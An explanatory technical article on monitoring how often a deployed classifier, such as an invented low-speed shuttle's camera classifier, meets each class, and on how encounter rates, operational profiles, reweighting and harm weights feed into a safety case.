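# Monitoring how often a classifier meets each class, and what the safety case assumed

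## Why a classifier's safety depends on what it meets

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. In a self-driving vehicle, a classifier might label every object in the camera's view as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the driving software then slows, waits or steers based on that label. Most classifiers of this kind learn from labelled examples, and some of the labels they produce are wrong. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that perception systems that learn from data will never be perfect, and that the rest of the design therefore has to allow for their errors.

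The harm a classifier's errors cause depends on how often it meets each class, how likely it is to mislabel that class, and how bad the consequences are. Engineers can measure error rates on test data and analyse consequences before the system goes into service. But the frequency of each class depends on the road, and it can change the week a new cycle lane opens. Encounter-rate monitoring means counting how often a classifier in service meets each class and comparing the result with the rate assumed in the argument for the system's safety.

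### An invented shuttle

In an invented example, a low-speed shuttle with a three-class camera classifier carries passengers around a town centre and has 200 encounters an hour. An encounter is one meeting with one object, no matter how many camera frames the object appears in. A cyclist in view for ten seconds, at 30 frames a second, appears in 300 frames but counts as one encounter.

| True class (invented data) | Assumed encounter share | Encounters an hour | Predicted vehicle | Predicted pedestrian | Predicted cyclist | Harm weight of each error |
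|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.80 | 160 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 for either error |
| Pedestrian | 0.18 | 36 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 10 as vehicle, 1 as cyclist |
| Cyclist | 0.02 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 10 as vehicle, 2 as pedestrian |

The encounter share is the fraction of all encounters that belong to a class. Multiplying it by 200 gives the encounter rate per hour. The three columns of predictions make up the confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each prediction for each true class. Each of its rows adds up to 1. On average, the classifier labels eight of every ten cyclists correctly, one as a vehicle and one as a pedestrian.

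A harm weight is the expected harm from mistaking one class for another. Only the ratios between the weights matter for now. Mistaking a vehicle for something smaller mostly causes needless stops, so its weight is 0.1. Mistaking a cyclist for a vehicle has a weight a hundred times larger, because the shuttle may then predict that the cyclist will hold a lane and pull away like a car.

### The same classifier on another route

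Overall accuracy is the fraction of encounters that the classifier labels correctly. For the invented shuttle it is each class's share times the probability of a correct label, added up:

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.971

Half of the numbers in that sum describe the classifier. The other half describe the town.

On an invented riverside route, cyclists make up 0.10 of the shuttle's encounters, vehicles 0.72 and pedestrians 0.18 as before. The software, the camera and the confusion matrix stay the same. Accuracy falls to 0.957, a drop few people would notice in a monthly report. But the shuttle now meets 20 cyclists an hour, up from 4, and mislabels 4 of them, up from 0.8. It mistakes a cyclist for a vehicle twice an hour, compared with 0.4 times in town. If the safety limit for that mistake were between 0.4 and 2 an hour, the shuttle would meet it in the town centre but not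 by the river.

Accuracy can also stay the same when the mix changes. With shares of 0.90 for vehicles, 0.06 for pedestrians and 0.04 for cyclists, the invented shuttle's accuracy is again exactly 0.971, yet it meets and mislabels twice as many cyclists as it would under the assumed mix. (It mislabels only a third as many pedestrians, so this mix is not more dangerous overall.) With this confusion matrix, a change of mix alone can put accuracy anywhere from 0.80, on a road with only cyclists, to 0.98, on a road with only vehicles. Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for an engineer to track, or at least not enough on its own.

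Other summary scores behave the same way. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives a medical example of a method that always correctly identifies 80% of malignant cases and 90% of benign ones. When malignant cases fall from half of the data to a tenth, the Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score with a maximum of 1, falls from 0.70 to 0.56, even though the method has not changed.

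The effect on precision, the fraction of a detector's positive reports that are true, can be far larger. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares three uses of one detector. Precision was 1.00 where the class of interest made up all of the data, 0.91 where it made up 82%, and 0.183 where it made up 10.5%. Someone who treated precision as a fixed property of the detector would have averaged the first two results and expected about 0.955 in the third. Bayes' rule predicts 0.177 from the class's share of the data and the detector's error rates, so anyone who knew the share could have foreseen the drop. The invented shuttle shows a milder version of this effect. Only 54% of its "cyclist" labels are correct in the assumed mix, compared with 86% by the river, although the classifier is no better at recognising a cyclist there.

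Statisticians call this kind of change label shift: the class shares change, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. For example, there are more cyclists by the river than in town, but they look the same. The confusion matrix must then stay fixed, because an unchanged program given the same kinds of cyclist images will misclassify the same fraction of them. Medical researchers use the term prevalence shift. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which is about detecting early cancer in the gullet, describes it as a change in the prior probability of disease between development and deployment, and lists biased sample selection and the season among its common causes. Both can also affect road tests, since a test drive in February will find few bicycles.

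The label shift assumption fails when the cyclists themselves start to look different, for example because they now ride at night. Each row of a confusion matrix is an average over light, weather and distance. To measure how much detection can vary within such an average, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, ran an object detector on 10,000 driving images and counted how many of the people in them it found. It found 65% over all conditions, 65% on clear days and 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 people out of 22, a sample too small to estimate the rate precisely but hard to reconcile with 65%. If fog became common, the pooled figure would be too high even if the share of pedestrians stayed the same.

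### From a list of conditions to a profile of use

The decision to let the shuttle run by the river depends on its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim. For systems with learned components, these claims tend to be probabilities. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) breaks a safety target for a whole vehicle down into requirements on its components, including a maximum probability of error for the classifier. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, and according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global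 rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it takes a safety-case approach.

The "stated use" is usually an operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. The National Academies give the example of a driving system for use only on freeways, in daytime and good weather. Suppose the invented shuttle's domain is streets with a low speed limit, in daylight and without snow. The riverside route meets all of these conditions, so the shuttle could move there without leaving its domain, yet it would mislabel five times as many cyclists. The domain describes what the shuttle may encounter, but calculating risk also requires knowing how often.

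Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone put a neural network in a vehicle. They developed the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input or situation occurs in use. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, did most to establish it. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) traces the concept to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues, who wanted software tests to be realistic and reliability figures to reflect that realism. Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that nobody can test every possible input. But some inputs occur more often than others, and if testers draw their cases in the same proportions, they can use ordinary statistics to estimate how often the software will fail in the field.

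In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa describes a call-forwarding product whose profile lists each operation with its probability. Processing a fax call received 17% of the tests, or 85 out of 500. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) also uses the profile to guide development. Teams would spend effort on each function in proportion to its use, and if the schedule forced them to stop testing early, the most-used operations would have had the most testing.

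That rule suits a telephone company better than a shuttle. Allocating tests by frequency alone would give the invented shuttle only 10 cyclists in 500 test encounters, far too few to estimate precisely the error rate for the class with the worst errors. Musa's procedure adjusts the frequencies for critical operations, and a safety engineer would have to rely heavily on that adjustment. Testing a rare class more often than it occurs does not distort the estimate, as long as the engineer weights the results back to the frequencies of real use.

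Early studies of software show how strongly failure rates depend on use. Musa and Ackerman report a study at Hewlett-Packard of the software inside two computer terminals. Test engineers worked the first terminal much harder than customers did and tried to make it fail, and it failed about 48,000 times as often as in the field. Applied to tests of the second terminal, the same factor predicted failures at 1.41% a year, and the observed figure was 1.58%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) recounts a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in some 5,000 years of use on average. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

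Musa and Ackerman's simplest model applies to software that nobody is changing, such as the program stored permanently in a terminal. In this model, the expected number of failures is a constant rate times the running time. The rate stays constant only if both the software and its operational profile stay the same, which is the condition most relevant to monitoring. Freezing a classifier after testing keeps the software the same, but its operational profile can still change.

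Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, applied the profile to neural networks. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate the probability of error in each cell, and multiply it by the probability that the next input falls in that cell. The sum of these products is the probability of misclassification per input. The invented shuttle's error rate of 0.029 (1 minus its accuracy) is the same kind of sum, with three very large cells.

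In one trial, the network had to sort points on a square into two classes. Its average error over all cells was 0.0030. Weighted by the profile, the error was 0.0049, more than 50% higher, because the inputs were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where the network made most of its mistakes. On another set of points, spread almost evenly, the two figures were close, at 0.0080 and 0.0083.

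Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary test accuracy estimates reliability in use only if the test data statistically represent the profile. They warn that developers often collect similar amounts of data for every class because they do not know the future profile. A balanced test of the invented shuttle, with equal numbers of each class, would give an accuracy of 0.91, which is not its accuracy on either route.

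The idea has since been applied to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the operational profile as a probability distribution of inputs. Zhao reports that, in that work, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its inferred reliability changed substantially with the assumed mix of the two. For self-driving vehicles, Zhao asks for probabilities within the operational design domain as well as the list of possible scenarios. A set of encounter shares is about the coarsest profile that meets this request. It leaves out weather, light and speed, but a vehicle can estimate it from labels it already produces.

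### The loop a monitor has to close

A safety case that relies on a cyclist share of 0.02 depends on a traffic forecast, which will go out of date. In 1989 Musa and Ackerman suggested that suppliers build usage meters into their products to count transactions or commands, so that customers could send in the readings with their failure reports. The new UN regulation imposes a broader duty on manufacturers, who must monitor and report performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This monitoring is closely tied to the safety case because manufacturers must feed what they learn in service back into their hazard analysis, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft.

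Monitoring for the invented shuttle starts from the recorded assumption that it meets 4 cyclists an hour. In service, the software counts the labels that the classifier produces. This count must be corrected to estimate the encounter rate, because the classifier will issue about 5.9 "cyclist" labels for every 4 real cyclists. Most of the extra labels come from mislabelling some of the 160 vehicles that pass in the same hour. The safety engineer then has to decide whether the corrected rate differs from the assumed rate by more than chance would explain. The engineer also has to check the risk, which is the sum, over every kind of error, of encounter rate times error probability times harm weight. If the risk no longer meets its limit, the operator can slow the shuttle, change its route or withdraw it while the engineers revise the argument. They then compare the next counts with the rate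 assumed in the revised argument.

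## Choosing and recording the assumed encounter rates

A monitor can only check an assumption that some count could prove wrong. For example, an engineer who counts 9 cyclists an hour for a month knows that the assumption "The shuttle meets 4 cyclists an hour on the town-centre route, averaged over any four weeks of service" is false. This assumption is much better than "The shuttle rarely meets cyclists", which no count could contradict.

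Careful requirements can still omit the assumed encounter rates. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, specifies a hypothetical neural network that detects the signs beside airport runways. The network has to work in normal lighting and clear visibility, recognise a sign less than 75 metres away and find more than 95% of signs. The requirements contain no figure for how often an aircraft meets red mandatory signs or yellow information signs, so the choice of test images could unintentionally decide whether a network passes. For example, a network that found 99% of information signs but only 60% of mandatory ones would pass if one test sign in ten were mandatory (95.1% found overall) and fail if one in five were (91.2%).

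### What counts as one encounter

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) counts each run of a classifier as one case, however many sensor samples the run uses. The classifier in the paper is a safety monitor that allows or overrides a vehicle's planned movement. In the paper's invented log, the distance to a tracked object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres over six successive runs, which takes half a second at the logged approach speed. Over these runs, the monitor is right four times, raises one false alarm and misses one danger. Successive runs may depend on one another, so Salako and Muhammad regard independence as an approximation at best.

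A frame is too fine a unit for counting cyclists. Merging all the frames that show one object into one encounter removes much of the dependence between counts, although encounters with cyclists riding in a group are still dependent. Merging also changes each class's share of the count. Suppose the hypothetical shuttle keeps a vehicle in view for 3 seconds on average, a pedestrian for 5 and a cyclist for 10. Cyclists then make up 5.7% of frames but 2% of encounters.

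Under one possible merging rule for the invented shuttle, an encounter begins when the tracker, the software that follows an object from frame to frame, first places an object within 30 metres. It ends when the object has been out of view for five seconds, so a cyclist who disappears briefly behind a parked van is not counted twice. The encounter takes the label the classifier gave most often before the object came within 15 metres. Each rider in a group counts as a separate encounter.

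All of these numbers are choices that affect the rate. With a gap of half a second, a cyclist who passes behind three vans could count as four encounters. The engineers therefore have to fix the rule, give it a version number and apply it to the field recordings, the test set and the counts in service. The confusion matrix has to follow the same rule, because multiplying an error probability per frame by a number of encounters per hour does not give errors per hour.

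### Shares, rates and sub-domains

Recording each class's share of encounters together with the total number of encounters per hour shows changes in both the amount of traffic and its mix. If traffic doubles and the invented shuttle has 400 encounters an hour, the cyclist share alone would not show the change because it stays at 0.02, but the shuttle now mistakes a cyclist for a vehicle 0.8 times an hour, up from 0.4. If instead half the vehicles disappear, the cyclist rate alone would not show the change because the shuttle still meets 4 cyclists an hour. But the cyclist share rises to 0.033, and a larger fraction of the shuttle's "cyclist" labels are correct.

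The choice between hours and miles should follow the safety target. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) explains that the general safety standard IEC 61508 uses a failure rate for functions that run continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a failure probability for functions that act on demand. The hourly and per-mile encounter rates can also diverge when speed changes. The invented shuttle meets 4 cyclists an hour, which at 8 miles an hour is one every two miles. If congestion halves its speed and it still meets 4 an hour, the rate per mile doubles.

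A single average can hide a dangerous combination of conditions. Suppose it rains for a fifth of the invented shuttle's service hours, and the classifier mislabels 15% of cyclists in the dry and 40% in the rain. If the shuttle meets 4 cyclists an hour in both conditions, the classifier mislabels 20% of them overall, or 0.8 an hour, as in the confusion matrix. If a delivery firm then opens and the shuttle meets 12 cyclists an hour in the rain but only 2 in the dry, the average is still 4 an hour, but the classifier mislabels 1.2 an hour.

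Rain therefore needs its own figures, as does any other condition in which the errors or their harm differ and the encounter rate can change separately. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives a similar criterion for language models, which is to divide the inputs until those within each group are interchangeable in difficulty. The riverside route needs separate figures because its rates differ. Night would need them if the operator extended the service beyond daylight.

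Splitting the records by operating condition leaves fewer in each group. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, so 400 recorded cyclists spread evenly over them would leave 50 in each. A practical compromise is to log more conditions than the safety case uses. Salako and Muhammad suggest tagging each run with the operating conditions and the software version, so that an assessor can later select a subset such as dry urban junctions by day within one speed band.

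### Where the figure comes from

Field recordings are the best source, because engineers can apply the merging rule to them directly. Salako and Muhammad cite a large US trial of warning systems in which vehicles recorded sensor data ten times a second alongside video, and analysts later noted the road layout, lighting and weather. If the invented shuttle's operator records 100 hours and people label all 20,000 encounters, about 400 will be cyclists. Assuming cyclists arrive independently, the 95% interval for their rate is about 3.6 to 4.4 an hour. Ten hours of recording would give about 2.9 to 5.4. Neither interval accounts for seasonal variation, such as the difference between February and July.

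Where recordings are scarce, Dong and colleagues suggest starting with historical data from similar products, having experts scale it, and adding simulated data. They note that an operational profile of raw inputs needs no manual labels. Encounter shares, however, refer to true classes, so they require manual labels for at least a sample.

Traffic statistics are cheap and can cover a whole year, but a moving vehicle meets road users at a different rate from the one a roadside counter records. Suppose a counter records 2 cyclists an hour riding towards the hypothetical shuttle at 15 km/h, and the shuttle also travels at 15 km/h. The closing speed is twice the cyclists' speed, so the shuttle meets 4 an hour. Incident statistics are a worse guide to frequency because they include only encounters that went wrong. They are more useful for finding classes that nobody thought to list.

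Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. Kläs and colleagues ask for estimates pessimistic enough to match the confidence claimed in the safety argument. Rates are easier to estimate pessimistically than shares. Shares add up to 1, so overestimating the share of cyclists means underestimating the share of some other class.

Car makers already estimate frequency under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. As Salako and Muhammad describe, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, and the ratings determine how rigorous development has to be. Exposure is how often, or for how long, a vehicle is in the situation where a fault would be dangerous. An annex to part 3 of the 2018 edition offers bands for rating exposure as guidance. The standard also has a class, E0, for situations that engineers consider incredible.

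| Exposure class | By duration | By frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | No figure | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2, low | Under 1% of operating time | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3, medium | 1% to 10% of operating time | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4, high | Over 10% of operating time | Almost every drive |

These bands are too wide for a monitor. If each cyclist is in view for ten seconds and no two overlap, the invented shuttle has a cyclist in view for 1.1% of its time in town and 5.6% by the river. Both figures fall in E3, which covers 3.6 to 36 cyclists an hour. By frequency, both routes are E4. The number of cyclists could therefore rise fivefold, from the town rate to the river rate, without changing the hazard analysis. An exposure class can show that an assumed rate is of the right order of magnitude, but the safety case needs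 a specific rate.

### Reweighting a test set

When a test set holds more cyclists than the road would supply, the engineer has to weight the results back to the profile. In an invented test with 1,000 encounters of each class, the shuttle's classifier mislabels 20 vehicles, 50 pedestrians and 200 cyclists, an error rate of 9%. The weight of each test encounter is its class's share in the profile divided by its share in the test set, which gives 2.4 for a vehicle, 0.54 for a pedestrian and 0.06 for a cyclist:

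(2.4 × 20 + 0.54 × 50 + 0.06 × 200) / 3,000 = 0.029

The same test also serves the riverside route, with that route's shares in the weights.

Each row of the confusion matrix is an estimate. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) describes the uncertainty in each row with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of fractions that add up to 1. Its parameters work like counts that start at 1 for each possible label, and the engineer adds the test results to them. For the 1,000 invented cyclists, this gives a probability of 0.101 that the classifier labels a cyclist as a vehicle, with a standard deviation of 0.0095. A test with the same class proportions as the road might contain only 10 cyclists. If the classifier labelled one of them as a vehicle, the estimate would be 0.154 and the standard deviation about 0.096, ten times as large.

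Reweighting by class corrects only the mix of classes. If all 1,000 test cyclists were recorded on one sunny afternoon, reweighting cannot show how the classifier performs in rain. Dong and colleagues also consider weighting individual examples and generating new ones to match the profile, which may take expert knowledge or historical data.

### Reliability when the profile is uncertain

Researchers have disagreed about how much an error in the profile matters, and *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) reviews the evidence. Musa found that in 99.4% of the configurations he studied, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. Chen and colleagues found that the error in the estimate grew linearly with the error in the profile. The invented shuttle suggests how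 both could be right, since moving it to the riverside route changes its overall error rate far less than it changes the number of cyclists it mislabels. A wrong profile matters most where errors are concentrated in one class and do the most harm there.

In their weighted sum over cells, Zhao and colleagues also carry through the uncertainty in each cell's share and error probability. For each cell, the variance of share times error is:

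error² × variance of share + share² × variance of error + variance of share × variance of error

They add these variances over all cells, assuming that the estimates are independent. Shares cannot be strictly independent, because they have to add up to 1.

For the invented shuttle's cyclists, the recordings give a share of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.001, and the test gives an error probability of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.013. The product is 0.004, and the share and the error probability contribute about equally to its uncertainty, 0.0002 and 0.00025 respectively. But if seasonal variation makes the share uncertain by 0.01, its contribution rises to 0.002, eight times that of the test. The engineers should then spend their money on recording more months, because testing another thousand cyclists would hardly reduce the uncertainty.

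In the first trial by Zhao and colleagues, with 62,500 cells, the 97.5% upper bound was only 0.000008 above the estimated error. This margin means little unless the data represent real use. The method is much harder to apply to images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 numbers and evaluated only the 170,000 most probable cells. The weighted error was 0.037, compared with an unweighted average of 0.107, but they gave no variance.

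Pietrantuono and colleagues use a two-stage Bayesian method to update the profile as the system runs. New requests update a Dirichlet distribution over each input-space part's share of use, while new successes and failures update a separate distribution for the failure probability in each part. In a contrived example with five parts, swapping the shares of the least reliable part (0.10) and a much more reliable one (0.40) doubles the expected failure probability from 0.0026 to 0.0052.

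They also tried the method on five web services that process text. They tested each service with equal shares, then simulated use with shares that differed by about 30%. The average error of the estimated failure probability fell from 0.0243 after testing to 0.0051 after 2,500 requests in simulated use. When the shares changed again partway through, old counts became misleading, so Pietrantuono and colleagues compared models with longer and shorter memories and kept whichever best predicted the latest requests. This cut the average error from 0.0285 to 0.0049. These figures come from one run for each service and profile. The method also assumes that the mix of inputs within each part stays fixed, much like the label shift assumption for the shuttle.

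When there are few observations, the starting counts strongly affect the estimated rates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* calls a single Dirichlet starting point rarely defensible when the usage log is small, and fixes only the total weight of the starting counts, which gives a range for each class's share. If the invented shuttle has met 2 cyclists in 100 encounters and the total starting weight is 2, the cyclist share lies between 2/102 and 4/102, or 0.020 and 0.039. After 400 cyclists in 20,000 encounters, the range is only about 0.0001 wide.

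Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, applies the two-stage method to road tests. Each operating condition has its own accident probability per mile, and a Dirichlet distribution describes how the miles divide among the conditions. In a hypothetical example, five vehicles drive 500 miles without an accident. Before the drive, there is 41% confidence that the overall accident probability is at most 0.002 per mile. A model that treats all miles alike raises this confidence to 56%, while Popov's model lowers it to 36%. The vehicles spent so many miles in the worst of five conditions that its expected share of miles rose from 10% to about 23%, which lowered confidence more than the lack of accidents raised it.

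Popov's result is a fair warning against counting miles without considering where the vehicles drove them, but the examples are all contrived, and the model assumes that the accident probabilities in different conditions are independent. The method also updates the profile from the miles driven, as if they were a sample of future use. If engineers deliberately sent the vehicles to difficult roads, the new profile describes the test plan rather than future use, and the result needs reweighting, as it would with an enriched test set.

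### Encounters outside the intended scope

A profile covers only the uses that its authors expected. Kläs and colleagues add a term for uses outside that scope. In their example, a component recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany, and the probability that it misses one without a warning must not exceed 0.002. They require 99.99% confidence, so the component can miss no more than 148 signs in 100,000 test images. But a car may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they count every such case as a failure.

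They put the probability of out-of-scope use at 0.0005, based on fleet data, past changes to signs and pessimistic expert estimates. The test then has to show a miss probability p that satisfies:

p × (1 − 0.0005) + 0.0005 ≤ 0.002

This lowers the limit on p from 0.002 to about 0.0015. An out-of-scope probability of 0.002 would use up the whole target, leaving no margin even with a perfect test result.

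Detecting out-of-scope use partly restores the limit on p. If half of the out-of-scope cases occur abroad and a satellite position check catches 99% of those, the probability of undetected out-of-scope use is about 0.00025 and the limit on p rises to about 0.00175. Kläs and colleagues question assigning a detection rate to more general detectors, because nobody has the representative data to measure it.

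The invented shuttle has the same problem with electric scooters, which belong to none of its three classes. If one encounter in 1,000 is with a scooter rider, the worst-case rule adds 0.2 failures an hour, half as many as come from mistaking cyclists for vehicles. Unlisted objects therefore need their own assumed encounter rate.

### The entry for the shuttle's cyclists

The entry below records the invented shuttle's cyclist share. The tolerable rate is the highest rate at which the calculated risk still meets its limit. It belongs in a separate entry because it changes when the harm weights or the classifier change, even if the traffic stays the same.

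| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Value | 0.02 |
| Unit | Fraction of all encounters, under merging rule version 1. With 200 encounters per hour of service, this is 4 cyclists an hour |
| Domain | Town-centre route, low speed limit, daylight, no snow. Wet and dry hours also have separate entries |
| Source | 100 hours of field recordings spread over a year. People labelled 20,000 encounters and found 400 cyclists |
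| Uncertainty | 0.018 to 0.022 from sampling (95% interval). 0.015 to 0.025 after allowing for the seasons, by expert judgement |
| Evidence that would refute it | A share outside 0.015 to 0.025 over any four weeks of service, after correction for classifier errors and allowance for chance |
| Owner | The operator's safety engineer, by name |
| Claim it supports | On this route, the classifier mistakes a cyclist for a vehicle 0.4 times an hour on average |

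## Calculating the risk and the highest tolerable rate

In the invented record, cyclists make up 2% of the shuttle's encounters. Whether 3% would be dangerous depends on how much harm the classifier's mistakes do to cyclists and how much risk the operator accepts. As Kaindl and Kramer note in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020), ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats a safety risk as the severity of a harm combined with its probability.

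The class risk is the expected harm from one encounter with a class. To find it, the engineer multiplies the probability of each wrong label by the harm weight of that error and adds up the products. Multiplying each class risk by the class's encounter share and adding again gives the risk per encounter:

class risk = sum over wrong labels of (error probability × harm weight)

risk per encounter = sum over true classes of (encounter share × class risk)

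| True class (invented data) | Class risk | Encounter share | Share × class risk | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.0016 | 2% |
| Pedestrian | 0.02 × 10 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.0414 | 62% |
| Cyclist | 0.10 × 10 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.0240 | 36% |
| All | | 1.00 | 0.0670 | 100% |

At 200 encounters an hour, the risk is 13.4 an hour. Cyclists make up 2% of encounters and 36% of the risk. An encounter with a cyclist carries five times the risk of one with a pedestrian. Pedestrians account for more of the total only because the shuttle meets nine times as many of them.

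Judging these figures requires a unit, so suppose a harm weight of 1 means a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury. The hypothetical shuttle would then seriously injure someone about once every 75,000 hours, or once every 20 years if it runs ten hours a day. By the river, where cyclists are 10% of encounters, the risk is 0.163 per encounter, and the shuttle would seriously injure someone about once every 8 years.

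*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses the same product in a score for medical classifiers. The score weights each case by its class's share times the severity of misclassifying it, so doubling either one has the same effect on the class's part of the total. The paper recommends a version of the score whose values remain comparable when the class mix changes, rather than one that divides by what a perfect classifier would achieve. Monitoring also requires that comparability, because it compares each month's risk with a fixed limit.

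### The tolerable share of cyclists

Suppose the invented operator has set a limit of 0.080 per encounter, which is 16 an hour. Cyclists can take up a larger share only if some other class takes up a smaller one, because the shares add up to 1. If people leave their cars at home and cycle, cyclists replace vehicles and the pedestrian share stays at 0.18. With c for the cyclist share, the risk is:

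0.18 × 0.23 + c × 1.2 + (0.82 − c) × 0.002 = 0.0430 + 1.198c

The risk reaches the limit of 0.080 when c is 0.031, so the highest tolerable cyclist share is about 3.1%. At 4% the risk would be 0.091. The record allows for a seasonal range of 1.5% to 2.5%, and at the top of that range the risk is 0.073, within the limit.

The tolerable share changes if a different class shrinks. If cyclists replace pedestrians, the tolerable cyclist share is 3.3%. The change is small because a cyclist's class risk is much higher than either of the others. If pedestrians replace vehicles, the tolerable pedestrian share is about 24%, but if they replace cyclists, every exchange lowers the risk, so there is no upper limit. An engineer who reports the 24% figure therefore also needs to state that it assumes pedestrians replace vehicles.

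When all three shares move at once, no single tolerable share can settle the question. The earlier mix of 90% vehicles, 6% pedestrians and 4% cyclists has more cyclists than the 3.1% figure allows, yet its risk is only 0.064, because two-thirds of the pedestrians have gone. A monitor can avoid this problem by checking the whole condition:

0.002 × vehicle share + 0.23 × pedestrian share + 1.2 × cyclist share ≤ 0.080

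The tolerable share of one class is still useful as a quick warning, and people can remember it.

Hourly rates don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the shuttle can meet more cyclists without meeting fewer vehicles. With 160 vehicles and 36 pedestrians an hour, the hourly limit of 16 allows about 6.2 cyclists. If all traffic doubles and the mix stays the same, the risk per encounter stays at 0.067 but the hourly risk rises to 26.8. An operator whose safety target is in injuries per hour therefore needs the hourly limit.

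### Which class to watch most closely

Moving a small share from one class to another changes the risk by that share times the difference between the two class risks. Moving one percentage point from vehicles to cyclists adds 0.012 to the risk, about five times the 0.0023 added by moving it from vehicles to pedestrians.

However, the pedestrian share can vary far more. Suppose the weekly market raises it from 0.18 to 0.26 and reduces the vehicle share by the same amount. The risk then rises by 0.018, to 0.085, which is over the limit. The seasonal rise in the cyclist share, from 0.020 to 0.025, adds only 0.006. The engineer should therefore rank classes by the difference in class risk times the largest plausible change in share on the route. If the monitor for the invented shuttle tracked only cyclists, because the classifier is worst at recognising them, it would miss the rise in pedestrians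 on market days.

### Setting the harm weights

Unlike the error probabilities and the shares, harm weights come mostly from judgement.

In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues grade errors in traffic scenes with plus signs. Mistaking a pedestrian for empty background gets four, because pedestrians are unprotected. Mistaking a vehicle for background gets three, mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle gets two, and every other error gets one. They leave engineers to turn these grades into numbers. The invented shuttle's table omits the two worst errors because it covers only objects that receive a label. A fuller table would have a fourth column for objects the system misses, probably with the largest weights.

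Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, calculate a numerical risk score for sign recognition errors. They start from failure modes and effects analysis, a standard engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and scores each one. They give every confusion between two signs a severity level. Level 0 errors, such as mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign, pose no safety risk. Level 1 errors have minor effects. Level 2 errors, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, may cause a serious accident. The three levels score 0, 1 and 10. To get the risk score, they multiply each error's probability by its severity score and add the results.

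Some of the ratings are debatable. In a German sign dataset, mistaking a stop sign for "go right" is level 0. In the second dataset, mistaking a stop sign for "front or right" is level 1. A driver who has seen a car run a stop sign might rate both as level 2.

Gao and colleagues' formula also implicitly fixes the class mix. They divide the count of each error by the size of the whole test set, so each probability already includes the true sign's share of the test images. The score describes a car that meets signs in those proportions. Dividing instead by the number of test images of each true sign would give a confusion matrix, which an engineer could combine with the sign shares for any road.

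Setting the weights by hand is tedious when there are many classes. The German set has 43, which makes 1,806 possible confusions. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026), a method for training medical classifiers, uses only three values: 1 for confusions between similar conditions, a higher penalty for false alarms, and a penalty at least as high for dangerous misses. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) arranges the classes in a tree and puts weights on its branches. If most of the weight is near the root, confusing two broad categories is penalized much more heavily than confusing two classes within the same category.

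Rules like these need exceptions. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of AI systems that respond to speech, sets severity by tiers, from 10 for life safety and 5 for financial loss or fraud down to 1 for poor service. It also sets 18 items by hand and records a reason for each, which is good practice for a safety case too. The weights changed the results considerably. Across 32 systems, the rank correlation between risk and accuracy was only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order.

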